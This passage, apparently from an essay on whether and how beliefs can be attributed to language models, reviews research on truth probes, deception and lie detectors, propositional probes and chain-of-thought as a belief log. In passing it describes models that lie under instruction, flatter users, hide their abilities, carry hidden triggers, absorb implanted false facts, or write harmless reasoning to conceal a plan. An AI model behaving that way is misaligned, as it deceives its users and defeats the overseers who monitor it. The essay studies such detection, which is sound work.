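| 0.2 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

A researcher could use a prize whose value doesn't depend on the weather, such as money, but then she has to know something about what the system wants. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the usual test for people, which is to offer them a choice between a dollar if one thing is true and a dollar if another is. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

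Looking inside the system may help. If one internal state holds the probability of a dry day, changing it should affect what the system pays for sun hats and whether it plans a picnic, while changing the value it puts on umbrellas should affect neither. A researcher could run these tests without interpreting everything the system believes, though she would have to consider several of its goals. The tests might fail, because a system that had only learned the three prices would have no separate states for probability and value, and its internals wouldn't be evidence for either row of the table over the other.

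### Measuring beliefs by supplying the goals

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) deal with the problem by telling models what to aim for. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, they predicted the results of social science experiments.

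The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and the rest required a decision. Most of the decisions came with explicit goals, which the researchers described in three equivalent ways. For example, they told the model that it should act if the probability was above one third, that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that gained 2 points if the event occurred and lost 1 if it didn't. If p is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above one third.

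They then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case by a single number, z, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the relationship is:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)

Here logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)), and β is positive, so a higher z makes "yes" more likely. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases, while each case has a single z for all questions. If a model stated one opinion and acted on another, no value of z would fit both the statement and the action.

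For the most capable models, the researchers could infer z from some answers and use it to predict the others. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80–95% of the time. They remained accurate for an area or a way of describing the goals that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

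Weaker models were less predictable, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet. This might be a failure to apply the same belief consistently, but Smolin and Wilder point out that it could also be risk aversion. A model may have preferences of its own in addition to the goals in the prompt.

This is good evidence that researchers can measure one belief at a time, since they can find a model's opinion about one patient without knowing its opinion about any other. However, researchers have to specify the model's goals in advance, so the method can't show what a model would aim for if nobody gave it a goal.

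### Looking for truth inside a network

Researchers have also tried to find beliefs by training probes on a network's activations for true and false sentences. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, argued that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter and tested some of these probes. Azaria and Mitchell had trained theirs on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were right over 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when they had also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

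Later work suggests an explanation. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes research by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions connected with truth, one of which depends on whether a sentence contains a negation. To see how this could mislead a probe, suppose that a sentence produces two numbers. The first is 1 for truths and −1 for falsehoods. The second is 2 for truths and −2 for falsehoods, but its sign reverses if the sentence contains a negation. A probe that adds the two numbers classifies every sentence without a negation correctly, because truths score 3 and falsehoods −3. But "Penguins cannot fly" is true and scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies it as false. A probe that used only the first number would classify both kinds of sentence correctly.

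Negation is therefore a fixable problem, but others like it may remain. To train a probe for truth, researchers need sentences whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that most of these sentences are also easy to verify online and widely believed. The probe may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth, and researchers can't tell which from the dataset.

### Four standards for belief

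Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before researchers treat it as a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What else a researcher has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually marks truths as true, on subjects the model should know about | The facts |
| Coherence | The model's verdicts fit together across rephrasings and logical combinations | The model's other beliefs |
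| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | Examples from those subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the state as a belief when it produces text | What the model is trying to do |

Accuracy and uniformity are the least holistic of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Accuracy resembles the principle of charity, as they acknowledge, but a researcher can check a model's judgment about penguins against the facts without knowing its judgments about anything else. Uniformity concerns many beliefs at once, but it implies only that researchers can read them all in the same way, not that the content of one depends on the others. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. A model that stored truths about geography in one way and truths about arithmetic in another could still have beliefs, but they would be harder to find.

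Coherence is holistic because it concerns how beliefs fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. If it also believes that Proust was French, it should believe that Paris is in France and Proust was French. Davidson held that attitudes that don't cohere in this way aren't beliefs. In practice, though, a researcher can test coherence a few sentences at a time.

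How a model uses a belief depends on its goals. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it had been using the state as a belief. But this inference relies on the assumption that the model is trying to help. If its goal were for the person to get wet, it might recommend the apple before the change and the umbrella afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest adviser, and that testing for use therefore requires "a more holistic understanding" of the model.

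Another limitation of the accuracy standard is that researchers sometimes want to find false beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied models trained on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true. The documents were most effective when they directly reinforced the claim and were consistent with its background story. Making them look realistic mattered much less. A holist might expect this, since a false claim is easier to believe along with others that support it, but the result isn't evidence that a model couldn't have had the belief without the supporting ones. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that for models trained on specially chosen data, it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the training than whether it is accurate.

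### Why lies are hard to detect

Someone who lies says something she believes is false, usually to mislead. A probe for lying therefore has to be sensitive to a relation between a belief, a statement and a goal. The labels on the training examples already depend on this relation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. To label one reply, researchers need the model's other answers as evidence of its belief, and they take its goal from the instructions.

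Deception probes often do very well on data similar to their training data and much worse on other data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists several possible reasons. Deception may be easy to mask, it may involve several directions, only some of which a probe captures, or the training examples may be too narrow. The probes may also be detecting something that accompanies deception.

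*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the last explanation. It tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, to see whether the probes would still flag falsehoods or would follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed. Using datasets that separated truth from other properties, the researchers found that many probes strongly tracked whether the model was obeying its instructions, or how likely its reply was. If every honest reply in the training data also obeys instructions, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting obedience.

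*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Performance here is the chance that a probe scores a deceptive reply higher than an honest one. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception raised that chance by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had more success with general probes, which it trained on the ways activations vary as a model plays different characters.

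These results don't rule out a common internal sign of deception, since better training data might reveal one, but there is no strong reason to expect one. A model that flatters its user and a model that hides its abilities both write things they may not believe, but they could otherwise be doing quite different things.

### Reading one proposition at a time

Probes for particular facts in a text have been more successful. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) trained the probes that Chalmers describes, which match the names in a text with attributes. For example, the probes can identify Greg as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. The training texts were simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same information appeared in a short story or in Spanish.

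The researchers then looked at three situations in which a model's answers don't reflect the text: when someone has inserted misleading instructions, when training has given the model a hidden trigger, and when the model relies on gender stereotypes. The propositions they decoded still matched the text. A researcher could therefore discover that a model had represented Laura as a physicist even if it later called her a nurse. The researcher would have to choose a limited list of possible names and occupations beforehand, but wouldn't need a theory of everything else the model represents.

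The probes may be detecting representations that aren't beliefs. A model reading a novel could represent Greg as a nurse without believing the novel is true, just as a human reader does.

There may also be no complete list of propositions to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that the models don't consistently encode the current contents of all the boxes in their activations. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the activations for the final token didn't contain this information. Perhaps the model works out what is in a particular box only when it needs to. If so, a thought log based on those activations would leave out facts that the model could easily have given if asked.

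### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look for beliefs inside a network are starting in the wrong place. The usual method is to list the features of belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that it is a belief. They argue that other attitudes may have the same features. One of these is *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case accordingly, without believing it. Their argument is roughly as follows:

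1. Beliefs and acceptances both guide what a system does, can concern any subject, and have to be fairly consistent.
2. They differ in how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake.
3. Probes trained on a list of true and false sentences don't test how a state responds to changes in evidence or stakes.
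4. So they can't show whether a state is a belief or an acceptance.

They conclude that researchers should begin by observing what models do in a wide range of realistic settings. They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They compare this with research on electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The scientists learned that signals from prey are much narrower only by watching the fish hunt. When they used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

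*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat claims listed in a prompt as true. The training made the models rely on the claims more, but they still gave up the claims when a user argued against them over several turns. Models that had learned a false claim from large numbers of synthetic documents held on to it better. The models' attitude to the claims in the prompt therefore looks more like acceptance than belief. But the models may have given up the claims only to please the user, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest about unstable answers in general. Testing behaviour in varied settings therefore leads back to the problem of the umbrella.

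Friedman and Duede's third step is a good criticism of existing probes, but it doesn't show that behaviour should come first. A researcher could vary the evidence and the stakes while recording a model's activations. If a state changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would be a reason to call it a belief. Friedman and Duede think such internal methods are worth pursuing but not enough by themselves.

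Cappelen and Dever report few attempts to identify desires one at a time. One account they discuss, from the philosopher Tim Schroeder, lists eight typical features of desire. Researchers might be able to check some of these separately, such as whether information about the desired thing tends to capture a system's attention. But the first feature is being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring the thing about, and researchers can't check that without knowing some of the system's beliefs.

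Intentions raise a similar problem. Friedman and Duede discuss research by a philosopher named Williams (not one of the two discussed earlier) on models that write rhyming couplets. These models can represent a word for the end of a line well before they reach it. But a model that has selected "hat" may still write a line that would also suit "cat". Williams takes this as evidence that the model isn't committed to "hat" the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often leave a second option open while carrying out a plan. Both interpretations fit what happens inside the network while it writes the line. To choose between them, researchers would need to know when the model switches to the second option and what it gains by switching.

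### Whether models are coherent enough

An interpreter who considers many attitudes at once needs them to fit together reasonably well. In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz distinguishes two senses in which philosophers have called thought systematic. The first is an ability to recombine ideas, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The second is an ideal of thinking that is consistent, coherent and based on principles. Recent networks can largely recombine ideas, but Queloz thinks they fall short of the ideal when they give an explanation that contradicts their other answers or has no rational connection with them.

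Even the ability to recombine ideas doesn't show that content is holistic. Fodor thought a mind could conceivably grasp "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", though in fact no such minds exist. Holists think that part of having a thought is being able to have related thoughts. Queloz describes a robot that says "The cat is on the mat" whenever it sees a cat on a mat, and can say nothing else. It is doubtful that the robot has any thoughts, even about cats. He also imagines a device that lights up near a certain kind of thing. Someone could use it to sort objects into two piles, but if she had no idea what followed from an object's being of that kind, the light would only label the objects.

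On this view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has to be active when the bridge comes up, and the network also has to use it appropriately, such as by inferring that the subject is in California. But a researcher could study these connections by starting from the feature and working outwards, without first interpreting the whole network.

The way models learn gives some reason to expect coherence. Beckmann and Queloz describe *grokking*, in which a network at first only memorises its training examples, then suddenly becomes good at new ones after a long period with little apparent progress. Its internal workings often become simpler as this happens, which suggests that a general procedure has replaced many memorised answers. Answers that come from one procedure are likely to agree with each other. But Beckmann and Queloz also argue that models differ radically from people because they use different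 mechanisms in parallel. When researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in Claude's activations for a Spanish passage, Claude answered questions as if the passage were in French but continued it in Spanish. Such a network may have no single state that is its belief about the passage's language.

Some models give more consistent probability estimates than others. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asked models to estimate probabilities in four datasets. A model's answers to the same prompt typically varied by about 0.10. The paper also tested prompts that explained how answers would be scored, which shouldn't affect an honest estimate. For a GPT model in its "high" setting, answers with and without this explanation differed by about 0.07, no more than one would expect from repetition. For a Llama model they differed by about 0.22, so an interpreter who took one of its answers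 to be its degree of belief could easily be misled.

Models' probabilities can also conflict with each other. Suppose that answering a question takes two steps. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to getting the first step right, and 0.5 to getting the second right if the first is, it should assign 0.3 to getting both right. If it assigns 0.7 instead, its probabilities are inconsistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes tests of this kind, notes that a model may fail them either because its beliefs are inconsistent or because the method for finding its confidence doesn't report those beliefs accurately.

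Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the best current models are coherent enough to interpret in some areas, at least when making a single decision with clear goals. This may not be true of an agent that pursues its own plan over many hours. Coherent behaviour also doesn't imply that a model has one internal state for each belief, because several mechanisms could produce answers that usually agree.

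### Written reasoning as a log of beliefs

A model's chain of thought looks like the log that Chalmers hopes for, since some of its sentences are explicit about whether they express beliefs, goals or suppositions. But chains of thought are often misleading, as Friedman and Duede also point out.

The reasoning a model writes still affects what it does next. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. Its decisions were also usually easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning than from those it gave after different reasoning. A log would therefore have to describe a particular run of a model, since another run might reach a different opinion from the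 same information.

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer without accurately describing what led to that answer. Suppose a model playing Werewolf writes that another player is suspicious because he has been quiet. This sentence may make the model more likely to vote against him, because the text it has already written becomes part of its input. But the player's name may have led the model to treat him as suspicious in the first place. Deleting the sentence would show whether the vote depended on it, but not why the model wrote it.

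To treat the sentences as sincere, a researcher must also make an assumption about the model's goals, because a model that wanted to conceal a plan could write harmless reasoning. She can test that assumption by comparing the text with other evidence. Suppose the model writes that Greg is a doctor, but she finds with a propositional probe that it represents him as a nurse, and it later asks him about his nursing shifts. She then has good reason to discount what it wrote. She would be judging one belief by a handful of related states and actions. This is more than Fodor's atomism seems to require, but much less than a theory of everything the model believes and wants.
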